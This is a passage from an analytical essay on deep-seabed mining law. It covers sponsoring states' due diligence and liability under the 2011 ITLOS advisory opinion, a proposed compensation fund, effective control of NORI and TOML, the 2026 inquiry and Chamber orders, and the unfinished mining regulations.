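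It also gave a practical reason not to set lighter duties for poor countries. Companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". The judges called such governments sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience shipowners use to register vessels in countries with lax rules. They warned that the spread of such states would weaken uniform protection of the sea. The warning was plausible, since foreign companies back several of the contractors that small states sponsor.

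The precautionary approach is an exception, because under Principle 15 states are to apply it "according to their capabilities". It may therefore be stricter for developed countries. The Chamber thought that the requirements in a particular case should depend on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field, rather than on its label as developed or developing. The duty to follow best environmental practices has no such qualification.

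This part of the opinion is hard to apply because the Chamber treated precaution both as a direct duty, which varies with a state's capability, and as part of due diligence, which is the same for every state. If a sponsor with two marine scientists overlooked a risk that a larger government would have noticed, it could cite its limited capability in its defense, but a claimant could reply that all sponsors must be treated equally. The opinion does not settle which argument would win.

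Following the same rules also costs small countries more relative to their size. Germany can add seabed mining to the work of its existing geological and environmental agencies, while a small island state may have to create an agency for one company. The Chamber said that other countries and the Authority should give developing states training and other help so that they can take part on an equal footing. That is better than lowering standards, but it works only if someone provides the help. A state can also decide not to sponsor a company that it cannot supervise.

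### When the sponsor has to pay

A contractor that breaks the rules is liable for the damage, but its breach does not make the sponsor liable. A claimant against the sponsor must show that the sponsor failed in its own duties and that this failure caused the damage. The Chamber said that the causal link "cannot be presumed". It also rejected some participants' argument for strict liability, under which a sponsor would pay even if it had done nothing wrong.

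A sponsor that is liable owes the actual amount of the damage, with no upper limit. If a company has two sponsors, each can be made to pay the whole sum, unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise. By contrast, a sponsor and its contractor are each liable only for their own failures, and the sponsor owes nothing once the contractor has paid in full.

The Chamber was less definite about who could sue. It mentioned the Authority, other miners, other users of the sea and coastal states. The Convention does not expressly allow the Authority to claim, but the Chamber thought a right to do so might follow from the Authority's role of acting on behalf of mankind. Any member state might also have a claim, because the duty to protect the high seas and the Area is owed to all.

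Suppose a mining contract requires a company to release its waste water near the seabed. To save money, the crew releases it much closer to the surface for several months and falsifies the records. The sediment drifts into a nearby country's waters and ruins its fishing season, causing $400 million in damage. The company goes bankrupt, and its assets and insurance pay $150 million.

The sponsor in this example has a modern mining law, checked the company's finances before issuing its certificate, inspected the ship and audited the records, and stopped the work as soon as it discovered the fraud. It has met its duty and owes nothing. The remaining $250 million is unpaid. A sponsor that had only a private agreement with the company would be in a different position, but the outcome would still depend on what the claimant could prove:

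| Sponsor's conduct | Did it cause the damage? | Company pays | Sponsor owes | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate law, inspections and penalties | Not relevant | $150 million | Nothing | $250 million |
| No law or inspections | Yes: an inspection would have exposed the practice early enough to prevent the damage | $150 million | $250 million | Nothing, if the sponsor can pay |
| No law or inspections | Not proven: the forged records would probably have deceived an inspector | $150 million | Nothing | $250 million |

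In the second case, the sponsor might be a small island state for which $250 million is a huge sum, so the claimant could still go unpaid. Nauru's fear of losing more than it had was therefore justified for a careless sponsor. For a careful one, the opinion was mostly reassuring, because a government controls whether it legislates and inspects, but not whether a company it sponsors commits fraud. Even a careful sponsor, though, cannot be sure it has done enough until a court examines what it did.

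Several states had argued that sponsors should have residual liability, meaning they would pay whatever the contractor could not. Others opposed this. The Chamber found that the Convention does not allow for residual liability, and it found no rule of customary law that would make a state pay for damage when it had done nothing unlawful.

The contractor's liability is limited too, since it covers only damage from wrongful acts. If a company removes the nodules as its plan of work allows, it lawfully destroys the animals living on them. Neither the company nor its sponsor owes compensation for that loss unless the contract or the regulations require it.

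### A fund for the unpaid damage

The Chamber twice suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for damage that neither the contractor nor the sponsor is required or able to pay for. Article 235 already mentions compensation funds and compulsory insurance as possible tools.

*Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area* (Wang, Wang and Pan, 2025) traces the proposal through drafts of the mining regulations. The 2016 and 2017 drafts did not mention it. A 2018 draft introduced an environmental liability trust fund, which the 2019 draft renamed the Environmental Compensation Fund. The 2025 draft describes the fund as a "last resort" that would pay for harm that the plan of work did not foresee or that resulted from a breach of the conditions of approval. Negotiators dropped an earlier condition that the harm be unlawful, which could have excluded some of the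 damage the fund was meant to cover. The draft also requires the Council to adopt detailed rules for the fund, and text still in brackets would make the first approval of a mining plan the deadline.

The negotiators have not settled where the money would come from. The draft lists a contribution from each contractor before it starts work, an annual levy, a share of any fines, investment income, voluntary payments by member states, contributions from sponsors and donations. Most of these are unreliable. The Authority had not fined a single contractor by 2018. In 2025, 65 member states, three of them sponsors, together owed it $971,756 in unpaid dues, about $15,000 each on average. Wang and colleagues doubt that governments behind on their dues will volunteer money for a fund.

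Two proposals in 2019 were an annual levy of 1 per cent, capped at $500 million, and a fixed annual payment with a ceiling of $100 million. If the 1 per cent applied to sales, a mine selling $500 million of metal a year would pay $5 million a year, or $25 million after five years, a tenth of the shortfall in the example above. Because the money would build up this slowly, the African Group wanted a substantial fee from each contractor before mining begins. In 2024 the contractors that Nauru, Tonga and Jamaica sponsor asked the Council to delete the annual levy.

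Nauru also objected to compulsory contributions from sponsors. It asked how much sponsors would pay, when, and how small island states could pay before they had earned anything from mining. It had sought the opinion to limit its liability, and a compulsory contribution would bring back part of the cost the Chamber had spared it. Mexico supported contributions from sponsors and pointed to the international funds that compensate for oil spills. Shipowners and the companies that receive the oil bear the cost of that compensation, so the funds are a better precedent for charging contractors than for charging sponsors.

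The 2025 draft also does not specify who can claim for damage. A country whose fishing grounds suffer has an obvious case. If the damage is to the seabed beyond any country's waters, the claimant might be the Authority, any member state or no one. The fund would cover only work under a mining contract, so it would not pay for damage from the equipment tests that explorers are planning.

The fund the Chamber suggested in 2011 was still unsettled in July 2026. International Seabed Authority's *31st Session of the Council* (2026) lists it among the topics assigned to the "Friends of the President", informal groups that work on unresolved parts of the text. When the Council discussed the standard terms of mining contracts on 16 July, many members called liability a key outstanding issue, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Without the fund, victims would still go uncompensated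 if the sponsoring state had been diligent and the contractor was bankrupt.

### How the climate opinions used the standard

International courts have since applied due diligence to greenhouse gas emissions, which come from every country, not just a few sponsors. In May 2024, in response to a request from a commission of small island states, the full Tribunal treated emissions as pollution of the sea and held that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. As in 2011, the obligation is one of effort rather than result, and a state breaches it by disregarding risks, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

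The Tribunal went further and called the standard "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. It said the standard can be even stricter for pollution that reaches other countries. But it allowed more variation between rich and poor countries than the Chamber had. States with more resources must do more, and a state's capabilities affect how it must carry out its duty.

*Doing the Utmost* (2025), a post on the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, compares the Tribunal's opinion with the 2025 climate opinions of the International Court of Justice and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The International Court of Justice held that an obligation of conduct is not inherently lighter than an obligation of result. It required a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, much as the Chamber had required of sponsors. It also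 held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, because that failure is the state's own omission. The Inter-American Court said diligence also requires access to information, continuous monitoring and supervision of companies' own risk assessments.

The International Court of Justice also clarified that due diligence is not a duty on its own. It is a standard for judging how well a state has performed some other obligation, so a claimant has to identify that obligation first. This is easy in a claim against a sponsoring state, because Article 139 imposes the obligation.

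None of the climate opinions concerned seabed mining, but they would probably influence a court judging a sponsor today. They leave governments less room to argue that they can decide for themselves what due diligence requires. They may also encourage poor sponsors to ask for a lower standard. The best answer to such a request is that a country cannot avoid producing emissions, but it can choose not to sponsor a mining company. The International Court of Justice also said that limited means do not justify a general exemption from due diligence. It expects more of a state as its economy grows. This is relevant to China and Singapore, which sponsor contractors in reserved areas as developing states.

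### Objections to the opinion

Critics complain that due diligence is too vague to guide a government in advance. EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* makes this criticism of the Tribunal's 2024 opinion, which did not explain what "stringent" requires or who decides how much precaution is enough. Much of the criticism also applies to the 2011 opinion. Nauru wanted to know its risk before it committed itself, and a duty to adopt "reasonably appropriate" laws makes that risk hard to estimate. But no single rule would have suited both Nauru and China, and the Chamber did list minimum requirements. The Authority could make the standard clearer by specifying in its regulations what sponsors must inspect and how often.

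Macchi (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Deep Seabed Mining*, argues that due diligence is a weak safeguard when so much about the harm is unknown. She focuses mainly on contractors' duties under the Authority's exploration regulations and draft mining regulations. Companies must assess and reduce their impact, but the rules do not clearly define how much harm is acceptable, so compliance could become box-ticking. She cites a 1989 simulated mining test off Peru, where researchers still found biodiversity losses decades later, and she favours a pause on mining.

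Her argument affects sponsors too. A government can largely meet its duty by copying the Authority's environmental rules into its law and enforcing them, so if those rules are weak, even a diligent sponsor will enforce weak rules. One could reply that precaution obliges a sponsor to respond to risks the rules overlook, and that a sponsor is free to set stricter standards than the Authority's. But a sponsor that expects income from a mine has little reason to do so, and there is no clear threshold for deciding when it has fallen short. The remedy would be to set limits on harm in the mining regulations.

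The burden of proof may be the most serious weakness. A claimant must show what proper supervision would have prevented, but the government and the company hold most of the evidence. Wang and colleagues note that some damage may appear only years later, when it will be very hard to trace to a particular operation. A negligent sponsor could therefore escape liability quite often. If the Chamber had presumed that the sponsor's failure caused the damage, the sponsor would have had to disprove it, which governments with good records could have done more easily than those with none. But the Convention refers to damage "caused by" the state's failure, and a presumption would have been hard to reconcile with the ordinary rule that the claimant proves its case.

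It is also debatable whether victims should bear the loss when nobody is at fault. Those who wanted residual liability could argue that a sponsor chooses to support a mine and expects to profit from it, while a fishing community has no say. But small countries would then be insuring companies much richer than themselves, which could end sponsorship by poor states. As the Chamber noted, treaties on oil pollution and nuclear accidents offer a compromise by imposing liability without fault but limiting the amount. The Authority's members could adopt a similar arrangement for contractors, backed by insurance and an industry-financed fund, but a court could not have created one by interpreting the Convention.

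## Who controls the contractors in practice

Nauru and Tonga sponsor the two companies whose applications led to the 2011 opinion, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). The two states registered the companies and are responsible for them, but The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed on Nasdaq, owns and runs both. NORI and TOML sued the Authority in June 2026, and the court papers show how closely the parent runs them together. The same director signed the power of attorney for each company, and the same lawyer represented both, according to the Seabed Disputes Chamber's order in NORI's case and ITLOS's order in TOML's, both titled *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (ITLOS, 2026).

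### What the sponsors receive and what they can check

TOML, a Tongan company, began as a subsidiary of Nautilus Minerals, which offered the Enterprise a joint venture in 2012. After Nautilus failed, The Metals Company, then called DeepGreen, bought TOML for $32 million in 2020. TOML kept its exploration contract and Tonga kept sponsoring it, although a different foreign firm now paid for and directed its work.

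The sponsors earn a little now and hope to earn more if mining begins. According to the parent's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, NORI pays Nauru an annual fee for administering the sponsorship and would also pay it for each tonne of nodules once production passed a minimum. TOML made a similar agreement with Tonga. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Tonga would receive about $2 a tonne, less than 0.5 per cent of the value the company expected. At that rate, a mine lifting 3 million tonnes a year would bring Tonga $6 million, or roughly 1 per cent of its national income. The company revised its agreements with both governments in 2025.

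Tonga passed a Seabed Minerals Act in 2014, and Nauru passed an International Seabed Minerals Act in 2015. Both laws provide for a national regulator to supervise sponsored companies. But NORI had signed its contract in July 2011 and TOML in January 2012, so each explored for at least two years while its sponsor lacked the legislation that the Chamber had just declared necessary.

Enforcing these laws is harder than passing them. Nauru has about 12,000 people and Tonga about 100,000, and the work takes place thousands of kilometres away under some five kilometres of water, so their officials must rely mostly on records, video and samples that the company supplies. A small agency could pay independent inspectors, but much of its income from sponsorship comes from the company they would be inspecting. Neither government would earn anything per tonne if its inspectors stopped the project, which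 gives both a reason to be lenient, though it doesn't prove that they have been.

### Sponsors that own their contractors, and one that does not

Germany's contractor, the Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, is part of the German government, which funds it and can order it to stop. Germany has had a seabed mining law since 1995, and a regional government mining office supervises the institute's work.

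Russia identifies even more closely with its contractor. TASS's *Russia granted exclusive right to continue ocean exploration in Pacific* reported that when the state-owned company Yuzhmorgeologiya obtained its latest extension, the natural resources ministry presented it as an extension of Russia's own exclusive right to explore. A contractor like this has no foreign parent that could take its data and move to another country's licensing system. But a government has little reason to publicise breaches by a company it owns, and any fine it imposed would move money from one public account to another.

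Britain, like Nauru, sponsors a company that has had foreign owners and an unstable parent. UK Seabed Resources is an English company that belonged to the American defence firm Lockheed Martin until 2023, when Lockheed sold it to Loke Marine Minerals of Norway. Loke went bankrupt in 2025. But under a 1981 act, amended in 2014, the company needs a British licence as well as its contract with the Authority. Britain can also pay for specialists out of its ordinary budget. Its income from sponsorship is negligible, so losing the company would do it little harm, which makes a threat to withdraw sponsorship more believable.

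### Registration or real control

Whether a company needs a second sponsor, and whether a developing state may sponsor it in a reserved area, depend on who effectively controls the company. But the Convention does not define effective control.

On one reading, a state controls a company if it registered the company and can regulate it under its own law. Nauru can license NORI, inspect it, penalise it and withdraw its sponsorship, which is enough on this reading. On the other, control belongs to whoever owns the company, pays for its work, appoints its directors and makes its decisions. NORI and TOML are then at least Canadian-controlled, and the parent's largest shareholders might point to other countries as well.

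| Question | Registration and regulation | Real economic control |
|---|---|---|
| Who must sponsor NORI and TOML? | Nauru and Tonga | Canada as well, if Canadians control the parent |
| May they hold reserved areas? | Yes | Only if a developing state controls them in fact |
| Do they count as one operator in rules against monopoly? | No, they are separate companies | Yes, because they share a parent |
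| Is the parent's conduct relevant to their contracts? | Only if it acts for them | Much more likely |

The economic reading could end both projects under the Authority. Canada has supported a moratorium since 2023 and would have to decide whether to sponsor a company that wants to mine. The two contract areas, each about 75,000 square kilometres, are both in reserved ground, so a second sponsor would not solve the problem. The requirement for a second sponsor applies only to control by another party to the Convention. If Americans turned out to control the parent, the United States would not have to sponsor anyone, because it is not a party, but the rule on reserved areas would still apply.

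The economic reading fits the text better. Article 153 lists nationality and effective control as separate conditions, and if registration settled both, the words "effectively controlled" would add nothing. The economic reading also responds to the Chamber's 2011 warning about sponsors of convenience. But it is hard to administer, because shares in a listed company change hands every day, and a lender or technical partner may have more say than the largest shareholder. Registration is easy to verify, and it identifies the government that can actually enforce the rules against the company. Developing states also have a practical objection to the economic reading, since few of them can pay for exploration and a strict test might leave the reserved areas to China, India and a handful of others.

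A compromise would keep registration as the test for ordinary sponsorship, require applicants to disclose their owners and financiers, and apply a stricter test to reserved areas. A parent company that controls several contractors could still count as one operator under the monopoly rules.

Delegates have not agreed on a test for effective control. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the July 2026 meetings improved their understanding of the concept and made progress on provisions against monopoly. The Netherlands wants a standard on effective control in place before the Council considers any application to mine. China wants to limit the first group of standards to those applicants need to prepare their applications. In March the Council left open what statement of liability a parent company should have to give. The final mining regulations would affect NORI and TOML mainly when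 those companies applied to the Authority for a mining contract, which neither has done.

### Reports, names and penalties

Sponsoring states supervise their contractors under national law, and the Authority supervises them under contract. Each contractor must send the Authority a report on its work, results and spending within 90 days of the end of each year. The Legal and Technical Commission reviews the reports and can send contractors questions through the Secretary-General. Contractors for sulphides and crusts must also return parts of their exploration areas as they narrow their search. In July 2026 the Council noted that South Korea had returned a third of its crust area and that the German institute had returned 75 per cent of its sulphide area.

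The Commission has little time for this. It met for two weeks in February and March 2026 and two more in June and July, and it also had to review applications, draft environmental limits and write standards for the mining regulations. Its work depends on consensus among its members. Many Council members backed its request in July for more administrative and technical help.

In 2024 the Commission adopted a procedure for contractors that ignore questions or answer them badly. Its three steps run over a calendar year, starting from the annual report, and can end with the Authority publishing the contractor's name. The Commission acknowledged that the treaties and regulations contain no express legal basis for naming a contractor that has not broken its contract. In July 2026 the Council nonetheless welcomed the Commission's naming of contractors that need continued attention and asked the Secretary-General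 to keep naming them in her annual report. It also urged their sponsors to tell the Authority about breaches and what they had done in response.

Publicity matters most to a firm that needs investors, and a government ministry may hardly notice it. The stronger sanctions are difficult to use. The Authority can suspend or end a contract only if the contractor defies a ruling or commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings. It can impose fines for lesser violations. Except in an environmental emergency, it cannot carry out these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court. A company that reports late and does poor science is therefore unlikely to lose its contract. These limits protect investment and shield contractors from a hostile majority in the Council, but they leave the Authority few practical options between publicly naming a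 contractor and removing it.

Sissel Eriksen, the Commission's chair, told the Council on 14 July 2026 that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily. But many had spent much less than planned, which the Commission took as a sign that they were slowing their exploration. The contractors blamed the lack of mining regulations, which they can also cite when they request an extension, since the delay is beyond their control. A contractor can therefore slow down, keep its exclusive area and wait. Because the regulations really are delayed, the Commission cannot easily tell a contractor that is waiting for rules from one that only wants to hold on to its area.

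### The inquiry that began in July 2025

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under United States law. The Council has no authority over that subsidiary, so on 21 July 2025 it told the Secretary-General to demand information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. It also asked the Commission to report early in 2026 and to pay particular attention to the duty of contractors, and of everyone working or acting for them, to respect the multilateral legal framework.

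That wording covers employees, subcontractors and agents. It less clearly covers a parent company, since a parent does not normally act on behalf of its subsidiary. If NORI did nothing itself while a sister company applied for an American permit, the Authority would have to show either that NORI had helped or that the group should count as one enterprise. The dispute over effective control therefore affected a contract already in force.

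On 15 January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors. All replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of breaching their contracts. NORI and TOML added that the Council's decision was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to monitor contractors in this way. The Commission nonetheless picked out two contractors for "specific attention", and letters dated 16 March went to NORI and TOML.

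NORI had to answer three questions by 31 May. Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area or its minerals outside the Convention? Had it acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights in its own contract area? Did any of this include sharing exploration data with outsiders? The last question was probably the most important. Greenpeace later told the Council that NORI's data had directly informed the American applications. If the Commission found that sharing the data breached the contract, it would not need to decide who effectively controlled NORI.

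NORI did not answer the Commission's questions. On 21 April it asked what procedure the Commission was following and what facts and legal provisions the questions were based on. The Commission's chair replied on 13 May that the Commission was not in session and that she could not speak for it. Five days later, NORI declared a formal dispute. Its claim and TOML's reached the Tribunal on 5 June. They were the first contentious cases in the Chamber's history.

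### The hearing and the orders of 18 July 2026

The companies argued that the Authority had identified them as possible offenders without warning, evidence or a known procedure, and that the damage would be irreversible once the Commission had formed a view. They said they were not asking the judges to decide whether they had complied with their contracts. They relied heavily on the safeguards in the Commission's 2024 procedure. The Authority answered that its inquiry was separate from that procedure, although the letter of 16 March had cited both the 2024 criteria and the Council's 2025 decision.

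The Authority's main defence was that it had so far only sent private letters asking for information, which the contracts entitled it to do, and had made no finding. It had offered to extend the deadline to 5 July and to hold consultations on 29 and 30 June, which the companies declined. Its lawyers also relied on Article 189 of the Convention, which bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion. They suggested that if a contractor could sue over a list of questions, the judges would end up micromanaging the Authority.

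Nauru took part on NORI's side. The Authority tried to keep Nauru out of this stage of the case, but the Chamber held that a sponsoring state has a right to be heard on requests for urgent measures and gave it 30 minutes, with Vice-President Lionel Aingimea speaking for the government. Tonga also received notice but does not appear among the speakers in TOML's order. The passages the Chamber quotes from Nauru's argument concern NORI's right to know the case against it. None describes what Nauru had done to find out whether NORI was sharing data or helping its parent company. A sponsor may insist on fair treatment for its company, and the Council had expressly promised sponsors a right to respond, but due diligence also requires a sponsor to put its own questions to the company.

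The eleven judges unanimously held that they could not review the Authority's discretion to investigate, but could review whether it met its duty to investigate fairly. They found NORI's claimed right to fair treatment plausible and thought the Authority's assurances were too general to remove the risk of lasting harm. They rejected the Authority's argument that any loss would be financial, reasoning that money cannot usually make up for a contractor's lost chance to be heard.

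They did not order what NORI wanted most:

| NORI's request | The Chamber's response |
|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry until the final judgment | No |
| Take no further steps in the inquiry | No, but the Authority must follow due process |
| Keep any findings unpublished and unused | No |
| Prevent the inquiry from harming NORI's application for an extension | In part: due process in both procedures, and a formal record of the Authority's promise to keep them separate |
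| Do nothing to aggravate the dispute | Yes, but for both sides |

The Chamber also required the Authority to explain the procedure and the questions, so that NORI could answer meaningfully within a reasonable time, and told NORI to engage constructively. TOML obtained the same measures for the inquiry. The judges refused the Authority's request that the companies pay its costs, and ordered each party to report on its compliance by 31 August. The orders do not settle whether the inquiry was unfair or whether the companies broke their contracts.

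Both sides could therefore claim some success. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Gerard Barron, as saying that the Chamber had confirmed these protections were legal rights. The Authority had never denied that contractors have a right to due process, and it kept its inquiry. In a passage that attracted less notice, the judges observed that a contractor has no title of its own to the minerals, and that its permission to work comes entirely from the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract. This would help the Authority if it later argued that a contractor may not assist mining outside the system that gave it access.

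In *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer M. E. Salamanca-Aguado interprets the orders as making effective regulation and procedural fairness parts of the same legal order. This reading is fair, and the Authority could have avoided much of the dispute by stating its grounds in March. But the orders also let a contractor go to court before it has answered any questions. Because the Authority's expert body meets for four weeks a year, even a modest duty to explain can cause a long delay.

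### Five more years for NORI

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, and it had applied in January for an extension, but the lawsuit interrupted the review. Late in June, NORI's lawyer asked the Chamber's president to tell both sides not to do anything that might frustrate a later order. The president agreed, and the Authority's lawyers read his instruction so broadly that they advised the Commission to stop considering the extension as well. NORI then had to urge the Chamber to confirm that the review could go ahead. It argued that under the Council's rules, its contract would continue automatically until the Council could decide. The Authority maintained that the contract would expire. The Commission resumed its review on 7 July, and the Council approved the extension on 20 July, two days after the orders.

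Most delegations that spoke wanted to treat the extension separately from the inquiry. Brazil noted that approving the extension was not a judgment on compliance, and France, Germany and several others reserved the Authority's right to act on whatever the inquiry found. Costa Rica and Chile thought the Council should consider a contractor's record, including its good faith, when deciding on extensions. The Council approved NORI's application in the same terms as those of the German institute and of China's state seabed association. According to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), the government of Nauru, now officially Naoero, welcomed the result and described the Chamber's ruling as a decision in NORI's favour.

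Refusing the extension would have been hard to defend, because nobody had established a breach and the Authority had just promised the Chamber to keep the two procedures separate. But granting it made NORI harder to remove. The Authority could have declined to extend an expiring contract under the ordinary criteria, but ending a current one requires proof of serious, persistent and wilful violations. If the inquiry finds a lesser breach, NORI could keep its area until July 2031.

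The Council then set the end of its July 2027 meetings as the deadline for the Commission to give the companies the information that the Chamber had ordered. The companies would have to answer fully only after that. The inquiry will have lasted two years by then, while The Metals Company expects an American decision on its application by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). TOML's own fifteen-year contract expires in January 2027, so the Council may face the same choice again before the Commission has finished.

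### Contractors' influence on the Authority

A contractor's easiest route into the Authority is through its sponsor. Companies can attend as observers or as part of a government's delegation, but only governments vote. In 2019 Nauru let Barron address the Council from its seat. Two years later it invoked the 1994 Agreement's two-year deadline for completing the mining regulations, on the ground that NORI intended to apply to mine. Both acts were lawful. A small state and its only contractor may well want the same thing, and governments with state-owned contractors routinely speak for them at meetings. But Nauru's actions gave a foreign company the use of a government's procedural rights.

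The Secretariat has also faced accusations of getting too close to contractors. The New York Times reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that starting in 2007 its officials had given executives of the firm that became The Metals Company data identifying some of the most valuable reserved tracts. The Authority denied breaking its rules. If the report is right, the company paid nothing for information that other developing states and the Enterprise could have used to choose their own sites.

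Members of the Legal and Technical Commission serve as individual experts, and the Convention bars them from having a financial interest in seabed mining. But governments nominate them, and some have worked for institutes that hold contracts. When a Namibian member and a South Korean member resigned in 2026, the Council replaced each with someone from the same country, and South Korea sponsors seabed mining. Most people who understand the deep seabed have worked with a contractor, so a complete ban on people with such ties would exclude much of the available expertise. It would be more practical to require members to disclose their ties and step aside from decisions about their own institution. However, the Commission does most of its work in closed session, so outsiders could not easily tell whether such a rule was working.

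The Commission also helps decide who receives a contract and later judges the contractor's performance. A 2018 report by the then Secretary-General called this combination an "inherent conflict of interest". Environmental groups generally worry that a body which approves contractors will be reluctant to find fault with them. In 2026 NORI also objected to the combination, but for the opposite reason, arguing that a body suspecting it of a breach might not judge its extension fairly. The Chamber quoted the 2018 report in support of separating the two roles. The Authority replied that many international organisations give one body several such tasks. A separate compliance committee would address both concerns, and negotiators have discussed one for the mining stage. In July 2026 delegates agreed that the Authority should have a general whistle-blower protection policy, and Germany asked that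 it cover exploration, but they have not adopted a text.

The Authority's dependence on contractors for data may matter more than personal connections. Contractors carry out most of the surveys on which the Commission must base environmental limits. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists, told the Council in July that the contractors' uneven sampling could leave considerable gaps in the baseline. The Authority can demand better work, but it has no fleet to repeat a survey itself.

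Enforcement can also look risky when a contractor can apply elsewhere. Greenpeace warned the Council that failing to penalise companies that go outside the treaty would amount to permission. But if the Authority ended NORI's contract, NORI's parent company might have less reason to respect the rules, and Nauru would lose its contractor. State-owned contractors from China, Russia or Germany can't threaten to leave the treaty system as easily, because their governments are parties to the Convention and would be breaking their own obligations. The companies' influence has limits, since the Council opened an inquiry into two contractors despite their sponsors' support. The Council has not yet penalised either contractor.

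## The unfinished mining rules and the sharing of royalties

The Council adopted exploration regulations for nodules in 2000, for sulphides in 2010 and for crusts in 2012, but it has adopted none for exploitation. A company that applied for a mining contract today would not know what royalty it would owe, how much sediment it could stir up or who could order it to stop.

Exploration was easier to regulate than mining. An explorer takes samples, tests equipment on small patches of seabed and sells nothing, so the Council had no revenue to divide and little damage to put a price on. Explorers that had registered sites before the Authority existed were also waiting for contracts. Mining regulations have to settle royalties, environmental limits, inspections and liability, and the Council needs consensus on all of them.

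For years few governments had reason to hurry the mining rules, because nobody was ready to mine. The Council first negotiated from a single consolidated text in March 2024 and completed a second reading in July 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 30th Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2025), the text was still full of brackets, which mark wording that governments had not agreed on.

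### The two-year rule

Under paragraph 15 of the first section of the 1994 Agreement, a state can ask the Council to complete the mining regulations within two years if one of its companies or state bodies intends to apply for a mining contract. The state needs no support from other members. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work, based on the Convention, the Agreement and any regulations it has adopted provisionally. The rule assured industrial states that a hostile member could not use the consensus requirement to keep their companies out permanently.

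Nauru was the first to use the two-year rule. In June 2021 it notified the Authority that NORI intended to apply, which gave the Council until 9 July 2023 to finish the regulations. The Council held three sessions in 2022 and three in 2023 but did not finish them. In July 2023 it restated its view that nobody should mine commercially without regulations, undertook to discuss the rule at its next meeting if an application arrived, and aimed to adopt the regulations in 2025. It missed the 2025 target too. NORI has still not applied to the Authority, so the Council has never had to decide what the rule requires.

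An applicant would stress that the Council "shall" approve, and would argue that the rule exists to protect companies from the Council's delay, so letting the Council refuse them because the regulations are missing would defeat its purpose. Opponents would answer that the Council has to consider a plan before approving it, and could reject the plan after considering it. The Convention still obliges the Authority to protect the marine environment, and the Agreement requires an environmental assessment with every application. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a 2026 report by Bombaka and Tippet, a lawyer and an economist, that Greenpeace International commissioned and published, calls approval without regulations "highly contested" and says that the Council and most states think the missing regulations rule out mining in practice.

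The most natural interpretation is that the Council may not refuse a plan merely because it has not finished the regulations, but may refuse one that fails the treaties' own requirements, including those on the environment. Neither side's full claim fits the text. If approval were automatic, the word "consider" would add nothing, and if missing regulations were enough reason to refuse, the rule would never help an applicant.

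It is also unclear what provisional approval would allow. It might let a company start mining, or only hold its place until the Council adopts regulations and signs a contract. Few lenders would finance a mine on an approval whose terms could change a year later, which may be one reason no company has sought one. The rule is still in force because the Council's decisions cannot amend the Agreement.

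### The draft after July 2026

The Council worked through a third revision of the text in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates agreed the Council should consider a mining plan only after the Authority has adopted an environmental management plan for that region and type of mineral. They disagreed about whether to consider applications while such a plan is under review. One delegation wanted applications to go ahead after two years if the Authority had not produced a plan, which would amount to another two-year rule.

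The Legal and Technical Commission is still developing environmental threshold values, the levels of disturbance that a mine may not exceed. Ireland supported a focus on toxicity, cloudy water, noise and light, and also wanted limits on the loss of biodiversity and habitat. Brazil doubted that the science is good enough to define some of the values.

Belgium, China and Germany are leading the work on trials. Under the approach they outlined, a contractor would first carry out test mining, trying its equipment on a reduced scale during exploration and using the results in its impact assessment. It could not apply for a mining contract without doing this. Once it had the contract, it would carry out pilot mining to show that its commercial system worked and that the environmental effects were tolerable. Some delegates think one trial is enough. Others disagree about when to grant exemptions,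 and about whether the Council or only the Commission should decide that a pilot has succeeded. A strict rule on test mining could delay the first applications by years, since several contractors have already postponed their trials.

Delegates also have to decide who could stop a mine in an emergency. The options include the Council, which normally meets twice a year, the Secretary-General and a new compliance committee. Germany wants independent experts to monitor at least the early phase of mining and data to go directly to the Authority rather than through the contractor, but a few delegations opposed this. Canada and the Netherlands have drafted a standard for effective control that would examine the facts of each case instead of choosing between registration and economic control. The rights of coastal states, the protection of wrecks and other cultural heritage, and liability for damage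 also remain open. Britain warned that some issues no longer on the official list of outstanding matters still need significant work.

On 24 July the Council asked the Secretariat to circulate a draft roadmap with milestones by 31 October 2026 and to collect written comments until the end of the year. The Council will consider a revised roadmap and a new negotiating text when it meets from 8 to 19 March 2027, and it will meet again in July. The 24 July decision calls for "timely adoption" of the rules but sets no date. Malawi prefers a roadmap tied to finishing the substance of the rules, while Nauru complained that there was still no clear deadline five years after its notice.

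### The call for a pause

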